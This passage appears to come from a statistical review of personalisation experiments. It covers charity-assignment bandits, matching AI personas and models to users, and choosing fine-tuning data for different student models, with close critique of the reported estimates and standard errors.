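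The second pilot, in August 2021, recruited 3,064 people from a different survey company and used a bandit. This time the Salvation Army was the best single option, with an average of 6.3, and no rule clearly beat it. The estimated gains from trees of increasing depth were 0.04, 0.52 and −0.40, with standard errors of 0.5 to 0.7. Conservatives liked the Salvation Army about as much as the NRA, and liberals rated it 6.0, close to the 6.6 they gave their favourite, BLM. Choosing a different charity for each group therefore had little to gain over choosing the Salvation Army for everyone.

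Athey and colleagues therefore removed the Salvation Army from the main experiment, and they say they did this to illustrate the gains from personalising. This was a reasonable way to test the method, but it means the main experiment measures the gain over the best *remaining* charity. The resulting rule had an average rating of 5.7, lower than the 6.3 that the Salvation Army alone had achieved four months earlier. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different people, but it suggests that finding one option that nearly everyone likes can be better than targeting several options that divide people.

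### How TreeBagging works

For the main experiment, Athey and colleagues designed a bandit called TreeBagging. It resembles Thompson sampling, but it judges how likely an option is to be the best by how often small policy trees agree. It gave the first batch of participants random charities with equal probability. Before each later batch, it did the following:

1. It predicted how each past participant would have rated each charity and turned the predictions into doubly robust scores.
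2. It drew 50 random samples of past participants, with replacement, and fitted a small policy tree to each sample.
3. For each new participant, it counted how many of the 50 trees chose each charity. If 30 chose Greenpeace and 20 chose the NRA, their tentative probabilities were 60% and 40%.
4. It raised any probability below a floor and lowered the others to compensate.

For the $t$-th participant, the floor was

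$$f(t) = \frac{t^{-1/16}}{8}.$$

This falls very slowly, from about 9% after the first batch to 7.9% after 1,500 people, compared with 12.5% for equal chances. Near the end, the person in step 3 would therefore have only about a 31% chance of seeing Greenpeace and a 22% chance of seeing the NRA. Even if all 50 trees agreed on one charity, the chance of showing it would be just 45%.

A slow decline helps because a researcher can judge a rule only from people who happened to get the option the rule would have chosen. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call the relevant quantity the cover. It is the average, across people, of one divided by the probability that a person got their best option. A lower cover means a more precise estimate of the best rule's value. With eight equally likely charities, the cover is 8.

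Suppose that near the end of the experiment all the trees agree on the best charity for each person, but are right for only some people. Those people get their best charity with a probability of 45%, and the others get theirs with a probability of 7.9%. The cover is then below 8 if the trees are right for at least 45% of people. With a more traditional floor of $t^{-1/2}/8$, which is about 0.3% by this point, the trees would have to be right for 98% of people. A bandit with such a low floor therefore produces better data than a simple trial only if its trees already pick the best charity for nearly everyone, which is what the experiment is meant to find out.

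After the last batch, Athey and colleagues kept only the four charities that the trees had recommended most often: Greenpeace, the NRA, BLM and Planned Parenthood. They fitted trees of different depths to 80% of the remaining data, chose the depth that did best on the other 20%, and then fitted the final rule to all of it. This restriction reduces the chance of picking a charity because of a few ratings that were high by chance. It can also remove a popular charity that is few people's favourite. PETA, which was dropped, later had the second-highest average rating of the eight, although the estimate was imprecise.

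### Simulations against other designs

Running the experiment many times with different bandits would have been too expensive, so Athey and colleagues simulated it. They fitted a model to the second pilot that predicted how likely a person with given answers was to give each rating to each charity. They then drew artificial participants from the pilot and used the model to simulate their ratings. One setting of the model controlled how much tastes varied between people. They tried four values for it and ran each design over 1,000 times at each value.

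They compared TreeBagging with uniform assignment, Thompson sampling and two variants of Thompson sampling meant to learn better rules. These are the results for the setting in which tastes varied most:

| Design | Value of the learned rule | Average regret per person during the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform assignment | 6.031 | 5.553 |
| TreeBagging | 6.096 | 4.439 |
| Thompson sampling | 5.994 | 4.179 |
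| Exploration sampling | 6.028 | 4.325 |
| Top-two Thompson sampling | 6.014 | 4.315 |

Uniform assignment led to better rules than the three standard bandits in all 12 comparisons across the four settings. The two variants designed for learning rules performed worse here than their theory predicts. TreeBagging beat uniform assignment in every setting, improving the rule by about 1% and reducing regret by about 20%. Participants fared slightly better under Thompson sampling than under TreeBagging, but the resulting rule was worse.

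The advantage of uniform assignment over the standard bandits was less consistent in later simulations. When Athey and colleagues fitted the model to data from the main experiment instead, uniform assignment beat them in only 13 of 24 comparisons. When they combined both datasets, it won 31 of 39 comparisons and tied five at the reported precision. TreeBagging still produced a better rule than uniform assignment in every setting.

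These differences in the rule are all small. A 1% improvement is about 0.06 points on a scale from −10 to 10, while targeting gained nearly a whole point in the main experiment. How the researchers collected the data therefore mattered far less for future users than whether they targeted at all. The 20% reduction in regret is larger, at about 1.1 points per participant.

Athey and colleagues also used the simulations to decide how to divide the 3,000 planned participants between learning the rule and testing it. Using two thirds of them for learning instead of half would have produced a slightly better rule but left fewer people to test it on. They chose an even split, which gave them an over 99% chance of detecting the gain they expected.

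### Ten batches of learning

The main experiment ran in December 2021. The learning phase had 1,560 participants in ten batches, the first with 192 people and the others with 141 to 174. TreeBagging favoured the NRA at first, but by the sixth batch it was choosing Greenpeace most often, though it still favoured the NRA for Republicans. The average rating stopped rising after the fourth batch, and among liberals it ended lower than it started.

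Participants in this phase gave an average rating of 3.37. Athey and colleagues estimate that random charities would have averaged 1.91. They report a standard error of 0.83 for the second figure, but this is the typical error for a *single* charity (the root mean square of the eight errors). If the errors are independent, the standard error of the average is only about 0.29, and the bandit clearly benefited participants. An error of 0.83 would have made the improvement of 1.45 uncertain.

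The final rule used three of the 18 questions. Athey and colleagues list them in a presentation: whether the government should get tougher on immigration, whether it should do more about global warming, and whether the right to bear arms should be limited. The rule didn't use party affiliation.

### Testing the rule on new people

The evaluation phase had about 1,505 new participants. Each had a 35% chance of getting the charity the rule chose, a 35% chance of getting Greenpeace, and a 30% chance of getting one of the eight charities at random. The first two groups make the main comparison, between the rule and Greenpeace, precise, and the third provides some data for testing other rules later.

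The learned rule had an estimated value of 5.653, compared with 4.687 for showing everyone Greenpeace, the best single option. The difference of 0.966 has a reported standard error of 0.300, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment was designed to test whether a rule based on survey answers could beat the best single option, and the rule clearly did so for people whose data were not used to learn it.

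The gain differed greatly between the groups to which the rule assigned different charities. Each group's contribution to the overall average is its gain multiplied by its share of participants.

| Charity chosen by the rule | People | Average gain over Greenpeace | Contribution to the overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRA | 437 | +4.264 | +1.24 |
| BLM | 461 | −0.309 | −0.09 |
| Planned Parenthood | 125 | −2.137 | −0.18 |
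| Greenpeace | about 482 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | about 1,505 | +0.966 | +0.97 |

The gain from people matched with the NRA was larger than the rule's total gain. For the 39% matched with BLM or Planned Parenthood, the rule's choice did no better than Greenpeace on average and may have done worse. The experiment mainly showed that one group of people much prefers the NRA to Greenpeace.

A simpler rule would give the NRA to that group and Greenpeace to everyone else. Its estimated gain is 1.24 instead of 0.97. The 1.24 is probably not inflated much, because the NRA group's gain is so large that an analyst would have kept that group in almost any sample. The extra 0.27 is less reliable because it comes from dropping two groups *after* seeing that they did badly in this sample, and part of their poor result may be bad luck. Athey and colleagues would need fresh data to find out whether the simpler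 rule is better.

### How certain are the results for each group?

The reported standard errors for the three groups are suspiciously similar: 0.340 for the NRA, 0.305 for BLM and 0.346 for Planned Parenthood. The BLM group is nearly four times as large as the Planned Parenthood group, so the BLM standard error should be about half as large if ratings vary about equally in both groups. Combining the three errors also gives a standard error of about 0.15 for the overall gain, half the reported 0.300.

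The overall figure isn't quite right either. It equals $\sqrt{0.208^2 + 0.216^2}$, which would be correct if the two rules' values came from separate groups of people, but they come from the same people, about a third of whom would get Greenpeace under both rules.

A rough calculation can help decide between the two. Each person in the NRA group had a 38.75% chance of seeing the NRA (35% from the rule and 3.75% from the random charities) and the same chance of seeing Greenpeace, so about 169 of the 437 people saw each. Judging by the first pilot, ratings of one charity have a standard deviation of about 6, so the standard error for the NRA group should be around $6\sqrt{2/169} \approx 0.65$. The same method gives about 0.63 for BLM, 1.2 for Planned Parenthood and 0.3 for the overall gain. Good predictions of the ratings could reduce these errors, but probably by less than half.

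If these rough, larger errors are right, the NRA group's gain is still far too big to be chance, and the BLM result is compatible with a small benefit or a small loss. The Planned Parenthood result changes most, with a loss of 2.1 points going from nearly certain to doubtful. A researcher who trusted the reported errors would conclude that the rule had harmed those 125 people, while one who used the larger errors would want to test more people in that group.

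### Why party was a poor guide

Athey and colleagues also compared charities within familiar political groups, using everyone from both phases.

| Group | Best charity | Gain over Greenpeace | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Planned Parenthood | 0.464 | 0.519 |
| Conservatives and independents | NRA | 0.091 | 0.572 |
| Don't agree with restricting abortion | Planned Parenthood | 0.597 | 0.412 |
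| Agree with restricting abortion | NRA | 2.186 | 0.850 |

They describe the first gain, 0.464, as 7.2%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.55 to 1.48, so the data don't show that liberals prefer Planned Parenthood to Greenpeace. Percentages are also misleading on this scale because its zero is arbitrary. If the same ratings ran from 0 to 20, the first gain would be 2.8%, and the 71% gain they report for the last group would be 17%.

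A rule that gave liberals Planned Parenthood and everyone else the NRA would have gained only about 0.24 over Greenpeace, with an error of about 0.40. The learned rule, which used three questions about policy, gained much more. One reason for the difference is that the second group mixes Republicans with independents, who may not care for the NRA. A broad label like party can be much less useful than a specific question about what the options differ on, so a company shouldn't give up on matching just because an obvious grouping fails.

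Choosing charities by answers to the abortion question alone would have gained about 1.13, slightly more than the learned rule. But this figure is probably too high, because it was measured on the same data used to choose the best charity for each group.

### Similar experiments and simulations

In *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria*, Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2022) tested ways to discourage people from sharing false posts about COVID-19. They used the same design, learning first and then evaluating on new people. The outcome score subtracted one point for each intention to share a false post and added half a point for each intention to share a true one. The learning phase included 4,761 people, and the evaluation included another 10,531.

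Their learned rule, which chose between four messages, raised the score by 0.069 compared with no message. Nudging everyone to think about accuracy raised it by 0.066. The rule gave 83% of people the accuracy nudge, so it had little room to do better. Adaptive assignment also had no detectable benefit for participants in the learning phase.

A rule with only two options, the accuracy nudge and Facebook's tips for spotting false news, did better. It reduced intentions to share false posts by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the nudge alone (a difference of 1.0, with a standard error of 0.4). The rule gave the tips to 21% of people, who tended to have less experience with digital technology, and in this group the tips beat the nudge by 6.5 points. Offer-Westort and colleagues suggest that having fewer options reduced overfitting, and that intentions to share false posts gave a stronger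 signal than the combined score. They hadn't planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the disappointing result for the four-message rule.

Uniform assignment doesn't always beat standard bandits. *AExGym* (2024), a set of simulated experiments built from real data, includes a task based on bonuses for unemployed people in Pennsylvania who found work. With 50,000 people and six options, Thompson sampling and its variants produced better personalised rules than uniform assignment. The task had more than 30 times as many people as the charity experiment's learning phase, which gave the bandits much more time to recover from early mistakes. It may also have favoured these bandits because a linear model filled in the missing outcomes and the bandits assume that outcomes are linear. In other *AExGym* tasks, such as choosing among 95 microcredit sites, uniform assignment was often hard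 to beat.

Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026) propose in *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* that a company can use data from a simple trial it has already run to judge whether a bandit is worth trying. In their simulations, bandits that used covariates beat fixed assignment when effects differed between people, but added little otherwise. The differences they simulated were very large. In one example with three kinds of people, an option raised the success rate from 10% to 80% for the first kind, made no difference for the second, and lowered it from 80% to 10% for the third. If the three groups are equally common, giving each person the option that works best for them succeeds 70% of the time, compared with 47% for giving everyone the same option. Few real experiments have that much to gain from matching, and even the charity experiment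 showed a clear benefit only with its most popular option removed.

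## How much matching has gained with language models

Two studies come closest to measuring what matching adds with language models. In one, people worked with AI agents that had randomly chosen personalities, and independent raters judged the results. In the other, Fradkin and colleagues ran a simulation based on votes from Arena. Unlike the charity experiment, neither study tested a matching rule on new people.

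### A trial of AI personalities

For *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2026) hired 1,258 people in the United States to make display adverts for a real think tank, each paired with an AI agent. Each person first answered ten questions about the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. With only two questions per trait, the scores are noisy, like those from the similar questionnaire discussed earlier.

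The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For each trait, a virtual coin flip decided whether the agent's prompt described someone high or low in that trait, so there were 32 possible personas. Each person shared a workspace with an agent for 40 minutes. Every 10 seconds the agent could send a message, rewrite the text, pick or generate an image, or do nothing, but only the person could submit an advert. The pairs produced 7,266 adverts, nearly six per person.

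About 1,200 other people then rated each advert's text, its image and how likely they were to click on it. (The paper also gives the number as 1,995, apparently by mistake.) The quality index is the average of the three ratings.

Ju and Aral fitted a regression with a term for every pairing of a human trait $h$ with an AI trait $a$. If $T_h$ is a person's score on trait $h$, from 0 to 1, the effect of giving them an AI that is high rather than low in trait $a$ is

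$$\tau_a(T) = \beta_a + \sum_h \beta_{ha} T_h.$$

This is a CATE, with the five trait scores as covariates. Each $\beta_{ha}$ is the change in the effect between people with the lowest and the highest possible score on trait $h$. There are 25 pairings for each outcome, so about one would look significant at the 5% level by chance alone. Ju and Aral therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings. Three pairings survived it for the quality index, all with a negative sign:

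| Person | AI | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Extraverted | Conscientious | below 0.001 |
| Conscientious | Agreeable | 0.01 |
| Neurotic | Conscientious | 0.049 |

The first row shows that a conscientious AI, compared with an unconscientious one, did worse with the most extraverted people than with the least extraverted. Few people are at either extreme. In the model, the difference is half as large between someone a quarter of the way up the scale and someone three quarters of the way up.

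Ju and Aral stress that all three pairings reduced quality, but the minus signs depend on how they labelled the prompts. If the first row described an *unconscientious* AI instead, its sign would be positive. On text quality alone, they found positive signs for extraverts with extraverted AI, conscientious people with conscientious AI, and open people with conscientious AI. Two of these three pair people with an AI that shares their trait, although Ju and Aral conclude that pairing different traits works better than pairing similar ones.

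Participants also rated the teamwork in a 35-item questionnaire, and no single pairing had a statistically significant effect on these ratings after the correction. Taken together, the pairings had a detectable effect on social aspects of teamwork, such as mutual support and cohesion, but not on communication and coordination.

### How solid the pairing effects are

The regression for ad quality treats every rating as a separate observation, although each participant's adverts received about 38 ratings in total. Ratings of one person's work tend to resemble each other, so they contain less information than the same number of independent ratings. The main text doesn't describe an adjustment for this. If Ju and Aral made none, their p-values are too low, and the result for the third pairing, at 0.049, would probably not be statistically significant after adjustment.

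The personas also differed less than expected from their prompts. Ju and Aral scored the agents' messages for signs of each trait and found gaps of only 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations between the high and low versions. At that size, the high version would outscore the low one only about 54% of the time, versus 50% by chance. Newer models may follow such prompts more closely, which could enlarge or otherwise change the effects of pairing.

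They explain the bad pairings by proposing that people set on their own plans do worse with a compliant AI that never questions them. The chat logs barely support this. For extraverts, the rate of questioning was 0.331 with a conscientious AI and 0.335 with an unconscientious one. Agents of any kind pushed back in fewer than 1% of messages.

Ju and Aral also report that the effects of AI personality depended on people's experience with AI. But they asked about this experience after the 40-minute session, so the agent could have influenced the answers, especially about whether past experiences with chatbots had been positive.

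In a field test, 2,000 of the adverts ran on the social network X and were shown nearly five million times. Better images brought more clicks, and better text lowered the cost of each click. One effect of pairing on the click rate remained significant after correction. Neurotic people paired with neurotic AI made adverts that got more clicks than their rated quality would predict. This estimate leaves out any effect that pairing has through quality, whereas a company would care more about the total effect. X's bidding system also chose who saw each advert, so the clicks depend partly on the audience.

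### The missing comparison with one good persona

A company choosing personas needs to know whether matching would beat giving everyone the best single persona. Ju and Aral compared pairings with each other, but they didn't assign any group by a matching rule or report how much such a rule would gain over the best single persona.

Their results suggest that giving everyone the same well-chosen persona would provide much of the benefit of matching. When they left the pairings out of the regression, extraverted AI improved the text and conscientious AI made it worse. A company that gave everyone an extraverted, unconscientious AI would avoid two of the three pairings in the table without asking its users anything. It could avoid the third by also making the AI disagreeable, though this might not suit everyone.

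Matching would improve quality only if there is a crossover, with one AI better for some people and the other better for the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conscientious AI lowers quality by 0.10 standard deviations for someone in the middle of the extraversion scale, that the pairing effect is −0.40, and that people differ in no other trait. The AI would then lower quality by 0.30 for the most extraverted people and raise it by 0.10 for the least extraverted. Only people in the bottom quarter of the scale would benefit. If the effect in the middle were −0.20 instead, nobody would benefit, and the company should give everyone the unconscientious AI, even though the pairing effect is unchanged.

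The trial's data could give a rough answer for a simple rule. Each full persona went to only about 39 people, but about 629 people got each version of any one trait. If half the participants count as introverts, about 315 introverts worked with a conscientious AI and as many with an unconscientious one. That gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations in participants' average ad quality, but a smaller benefit could easily be missed.

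### Changing headlines

The paper first appeared as a preprint in November 2025, and its main pairings have since changed. MIT Sloan's *What is personality pairing?* gives the earlier results, that conscientious AI improved performance and teamwork for conscientious people and productivity for extraverts. In the 2026 version, conscientious AI still improves text quality for conscientious people, but no individual teamwork result remains. Extraverts with conscientious AI are now the main example of a bad pairing.

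Both results for extraverts may be true, since a pair can make more adverts of lower quality. Whether extraverts should get a conscientious AI would then depend on whether the company cares more about the number of adverts or their quality.

Ju and Aral also have a commercial interest in the answer. MIT Sloan's *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* (2026) identifies them as co-founders of Pairium AI, a company developing technology to personalise AI. This is a reason to want an independent replication of a few pairings chosen in advance, which Ju and Aral call "an excellent next step".

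### Estimating tastes from Arena votes

Fradkin and colleagues compared matching with the best single option. Arena picks the two models in each comparison at random, so users' tastes don't determine which models they see. The user chooses an answer, declares a tie or rejects both.

Fradkin and colleagues assumed that each answer has a value $V$ to the user. It depends on the answer's accuracy as judged by an AI, 13 features of its style, such as length, tables and links, and the model that wrote it. The weights on these vary between users and between prompts. If the user doesn't reject both answers, the probability of choosing answer A over answer B is

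$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}.$$

The unit of $V$ is the logit. An answer that leads by 0.2 logits wins 55% of the time, and one that leads by 1 logit wins 73%.

The weight on tables averages 0.16 logits, with a standard deviation of 0.78 between users. The average user therefore slightly prefers an answer with a table, but 42% of users prefer the same answer without one, which is a clear crossover. Only 9% prefer shorter answers, so on length users differ mostly in how much they like long ones. A company could make long answers the default, but any default on tables would be wrong for a large minority.

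Fradkin and colleagues then simulated users with tastes drawn from these distributions and collected ten models' answers to 4,916 prompts. The baseline was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest average value.

The simulation relies heavily on the assumption that each user's tastes last. The estimates treat each vote as if it came from a different person, so one user who likes tables on Monday and dislikes them on Tuesday looks the same as two users with fixed, opposite tastes. A router could learn fixed tastes from past votes, but not a passing mood. If much of the variation is passing, the gains below are too high.

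### Why knowing the user is not enough

The table gives predicted win rates against always using Gemini without special instructions. "Learned" tastes come from 40 choices a user made between pairs of answers.

| What the platform does | Answers generated per question | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the best model from the prompt | 1 | 50% |
| Picks one model per user, learned tastes | 1 | 53% |
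| Picks one model per user, known tastes | 1 | 55% |
| Uses the user and the prompt, learned tastes | 1 | 54% |
| Uses the user and the prompt, known tastes | 1 | 56% |
| Picks the best of ten models' answers for the average user | 10 | 54% |
| Picks the best of ten models' answers, learned tastes | 10 | 60% |
| Picks the best of ten Gemini answers, known tastes | 10 | 61% |
| Picks the best of ten models' answers, known tastes | 10 | 65% |
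| Tells Gemini what the user likes | 1 | 68% |
| Picks a model for the user, then tells it what they like | 1 | 72% |
| Picks the best of six models' ordinary and instructed answers | 12 | 77% |

If the platform knows users' tastes but must pick one model for each user, 53% of users get a model other than Gemini, but the win rate on new prompts is only 55%. The 47% who still get Gemini count as 50% wins, so those who switch must prefer their new model's answer about 59% of the time.

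That advantage is modest because a user's favourite model is best only on average. Fradkin and colleagues had nine of the models answer the same prompts five times each. For a user with average tastes, consistent differences between models explained about 7% of the variation in the answers' value. How well a model suited the prompt explained 24%, and chance differences between a model's answers to the same prompt explained 25%. Most of the rest came from some prompts being easier or harder for every model.

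The rise in win rate from 55% to 65% can't be credited to the prompt alone, because the platform with the 65% rate also has access to all ten finished answers. In logits, knowing the user's tastes gains 0.24 over Gemini. Adding a prediction based on the prompt raises this gain by 0.09, to 0.33, and adding access to the answers raises it by another 0.47, to 0.80.

Better predictions could recover part of this 0.47. Fradkin and colleagues tried a rule that used the average quality of each model's answers to the prompt, estimated from four samples. With known tastes, the rule achieved 65% of the gain over Gemini that a platform gets by seeing all ten answers. The remaining 35% came from picking answers that happened to turn out well. The ordinary prediction achieved 41% of the gain, but on a larger set of prompts.

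Generating ten answers also helps when they all come from the same model. A platform that knows the user's tastes wins 61% of the time by choosing among ten Gemini answers. For that platform, choosing among answers from ten different models beats choosing among ten Gemini answers 55% of the time, but for a platform that serves the average user, the figure is only 48%. A company that can't afford to generate ten answers for every question should expect a win rate much lower than 65% from routing alone.

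### Telling one model what the user likes

Adding instructions to the prompt gets a higher win rate than routing, with a single answer. For each of 100 simulated users, Fradkin and colleagues turned the strongest tastes into up to four requests, such as "Do not use any emojis", and added them to Gemini's prompt. The platform can then request the right style instead of having to find an answer that happens to have it, as a router does.

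The average gain from the personalised prompts was 1.1 logits under the intended user's tastes and −0.01 under a random other user's. The gain therefore came from fitting the prompts to the user, not from making them better for everyone.

The 68% has two problems, though. The first is that the same preference model chose the instructions and scored the answers. If the preference model estimates that a user likes links, Gemini adds links and the score goes up, even if the links don't work. If links had no value, the instructions would win 61% of the time, and choosing among ten models' answers would win 64%.

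Second, Fradkin and colleagues compared personalised instructions with Gemini's ordinary answers, not with the best single set of instructions for everyone. The average user likes longer answers and slightly prefers tables and emoji, so one improved prompt for everyone might win some of the same comparisons. The personalised instructions did poorly when tested on random other users, but that doesn't rule this out, because most of the 100 sets suit unusual tastes.

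The instructions kept 63% of their gain when tastes were learned from 40 comparisons instead of already known. Asking people directly whether they like short answers or tables might be easier. Such questions are more closely related to the choice than a personality test is, much as opinions on policy were more useful than party in the charity experiment. Fradkin and colleagues didn't test whether stated tastes would work as well as tastes learned from choices.

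### A router trained on simulated users

*PersonalizedRouter* (Dai, Feng and You, 2025) learns users' preferences from their past choices. It represents users, types of task, queries and models as points in a graph and links related points. A neural network passes information along the links, so a user's past choices affect the prediction of which model they would prefer for a new query.

Dai and colleagues tested the router on ten models and two kinds of artificial user. The first kind was a formula that gave different weights to quality and cost. With nine such users, the router's average reward was 0.255, compared with 0.221 for the best competing router and 0.304 for perfect choices. The second kind was an AI judge that played a described person and picked a favourite answer. The router predicted the favourite 44.7% of the time, compared with 40.7% for the best competitor. With about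 1,000 users, the router's lead for the AI judges was larger, at 31.3% to 19.6%.

These results show that the router can recover preferences the researchers put into the data. A formula always applies the same preferences, and an AI judge with a written profile is probably more consistent than a person. The competing routers also weren't designed to learn individual users' preferences, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of knowing the user from the benefit of using a different network.

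New users were harder to match. With only a few examples from each and no further training, the router earned a reward of 0.07 under the formulas, below the best competitor's 0.101. This matters for a writing company whose users mostly arrive without a history.

Dai and colleagues also tested the router with 40 real people, who chose among ten answers to each of 80 queries. The router predicted their choices 43.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% for the best competitor. If everyone answered all 80 queries and the researchers held out a fifth of the choices, as in their simulations, the difference is about 16 choices out of 640, which is too small to show that the router works better for real people.

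### Preference and benefit

Sometimes giving people what they prefer is itself a benefit. If someone wants a two-line answer without emoji, and the shorter answer leaves out nothing they need, the company serves them better by providing it. Many of the gains that Fradkin and colleagues predict are of this kind. They attribute nearly all of the gain from instructions to links, emoji, tables and length, and very little to changes in accuracy.

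But a preference win counts the same whether users chose a slightly more pleasant answer or a dangerously wrong answer over a correct one. In their estimates, a user with average tastes picks a fully accurate answer over one that scores 7 out of 10 for accuracy only 57% of the time, if the two are otherwise alike. The same user picks an answer that is one standard deviation longer 60% of the time. So an answer that is one standard deviation longer but scores 7 for accuracy should beat a fully accurate one slightly more than half the time.

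In their main model, 16% of users place no weight on accuracy. In an alternative that fits equally well, 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate answers. A model with three types of user fits better, and in it 35% place almost no weight on accuracy. These results may partly reflect the AI judge's mistakes, and some users may not have noticed errors in the answers. Whatever the reason, a rule that maximises these users' preferences would not favour correct answers for them.

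Matching on opinions is riskier still. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people talked to assistants with different personalities and opinions. They consistently preferred assistants that shared their opinions and found them more trustworthy. A company that assigned assistants by these preferences would give each group an AI that agreed with it, even on questions where the group was wrong.

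The personality trial has a better outcome measure in this respect, because independent raters judged the adverts. Users' own impressions may not be enough, since the three pairings with the clearest effects on ad quality in this trial had no individually detectable effect on how people rated the teamwork.

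## Choosing training data for each model

Developers can also use matching to choose a training set for each model. The covariates are then what the developer knows about the model before training, such as its size, family and current abilities. Most of the experiments below involve fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a fairly small set of examples. Often a "teacher" model writes the examples and a "student" model learns from them.

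If $Y(A)$ and $Y(B)$ are a model's test scores after training on set A or set B, the CATE is

$$\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y(B) - Y(A) \mid X = x\,].$$

The average is over models with covariates $x$ and over randomness in training, such as the order of the training examples. A crossover here means B is better for some kinds of model and A for others.

### Training copies of one model

A developer can copy a model, train one copy on dataset A and the other on dataset B, and see both outcomes. This isn't possible with people, since a novice can have only one first session with a writing assistant. The two copies start out identical, so there is no confounding. Averaging over runs with different random seeds reduces random variation and gives the effect on that particular model, not just on models like it.

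*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) did this with a student of under a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, whose count is the usual measure of its size). The student learned to summarise and classify articles using data from one of two teachers of equal size, only one of which was a reasoning model. Its summaries scored 75.1 with the reasoning teacher and 56.9 with the other. Three pairs of runs gave differences of 19.1, 17.5 and 17.9 points, so there is little doubt about the effect on this student. But the best data depended on the outcome measured. Data from a third teacher led to slightly worse summaries than the reasoning teacher's (71.0) but better classification, which scored 66.3 compared with 55.3 and 57.8 with the first two teachers.

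A developer comparing two teacher models should have each write several data sets. A teacher would write somewhat different data each time, so repeating only the training can understate the uncertainty. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the seed for generating the data mattered much more than the seed for training on it.

### Long or short solutions

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, provide the clearest evidence of a crossover. They trained ten student models on solutions to the same 7,500 maths problems. One data set had short solutions, and the other had long ones in which the teacher model reflected on its own reasoning. The scores are averages over five maths tests.

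| Student | Parameters (billions) | Short solutions | Long solutions | Long minus short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.5 | 19.5 | 14.8 | −4.7 |
| Qwen | 1.5 | 34.2 | 27.0 | −7.1 |
| Qwen | 3 | 43.4 | 40.3 | −3.1 |
| Qwen | 7 | 47.2 | 48.9 | +1.7 |
| Qwen | 14 | 54.3 | 59.2 | +4.9 |
| Qwen | 32 | 59.3 | 73.0 | +13.7 |
| Llama | 1 | 19.5 | 15.8 | −3.7 |
| Llama | 3 | 33.1 | 32.5 | −0.6 |
| Llama | 8 | 31.5 | 35.2 | +3.7 |
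| Llama | 70 | 54.3 | 58.2 | +3.8 |

Some of these differences are small. One test has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the average by 0.7 points, which is more than the gap for the 3-billion-parameter Llama. But the pattern is hard to attribute to chance, since all five student models with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions and all five larger ones did better with long solutions.

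The students average 40.5 when all of them get the long solutions and 42.4 when each gets its better set. The 1.9-point gain from matching is probably a slight overestimate, because the same scores are used to choose the data and to measure the gain.

Li and colleagues also compared solutions from a teacher with 72 billion parameters and one with 3 billion. The effect of the choice of teacher varied across students mostly in size. The large teacher was better for seven of the ten students, by up to 6.6 points, and choosing the better teacher for each student would have gained only 0.6 points on average over using the large one for all ten.

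The effect of a model's size may partly reflect how much it already knows. A small Qwen model specialised in maths had a much smaller gap in performance between training on long solutions and training on short ones than a general model of the same size. The score on a short maths test taken before training might therefore be a better covariate than the number of parameters.

A third option, mixing long and short solutions, might also reduce the need for matching. When Li and colleagues used one part long solutions to four parts short ones, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 45.9 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 35.1, better than either did with long or short solutions alone. If a mixture also worked well for large models, it could be the best single option, as the Salvation Army was in the charity pilot.

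### Selecting answers that fit the student

GRAPE, a method from *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025), gives each student its own training set. It collects several models' answers to each question and keeps the one that the student would have been most likely to write itself:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y}\ \pi_0(y \mid \text{question}),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the probability that the student gives to an answer before fine-tuning. On coding and maths tests, four students trained this way beat the same students trained on the original data, on the strongest teacher's answers, or on three times as much data. The lead over the best of these alternatives ranged from 2.7 to 11.6 points.

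This doesn't show that the students needed different data. Answers to which one student assigns a high probability may just be clear answers that would help any student. To find out, a developer would train each student on the answers chosen for another.

*How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) ran a swap of this kind on two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, using data that a strong teacher wrote together with each student. On one coding test, the smaller model lost 1.94% when it trained on the larger one's data, and the larger model lost 2.8% when it trained on the smaller one's. This is a true crossover, but the effects are small and come from only two models and one test.

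The length of training can also determine which data looks better. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) compared GRAPE's rule with its opposite, which keeps the answer to which the student assigns the lowest probability. The comparison used five Qwen students and ten tests. The table shows the average advantage of training on the unlikely answers after one pass through the data and after five.

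| Student's parameters (billions) | After one pass | After five passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −8.5 | −7.8 |
| 3 | −10.9 | −6.6 |
| 4 | −9.1 | −2.5 |
| 7 | −7.6 | +1.0 |
| 8 | −4.0 | +1.5 |

After one pass there is no crossover, and every student should get the likely answers. After five passes the two largest students do slightly better with unlikely ones, by 1.0 and 1.5 points. But Dang and colleagues report the best of 20 saved versions of each model on each test, which can inflate scores by chance, and these leads are small enough to come from that. The students also differ in more than size, since the 7-billion model specialises in maths and the 4- and 8-billion models belong to a newer generation. The change between one pass and five is better supported than the crossover, so a developer should choose the training data and the number of passes together.

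### When one teacher suits everyone

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, ran a larger comparison. Eleven teachers each solved 5,000 maths problems three times, and five students trained separately on each resulting data set. Yang and colleagues conclude that how well a teacher's data works is "highly student-specific". Their numbers suggest that matching matters much less than this implies:

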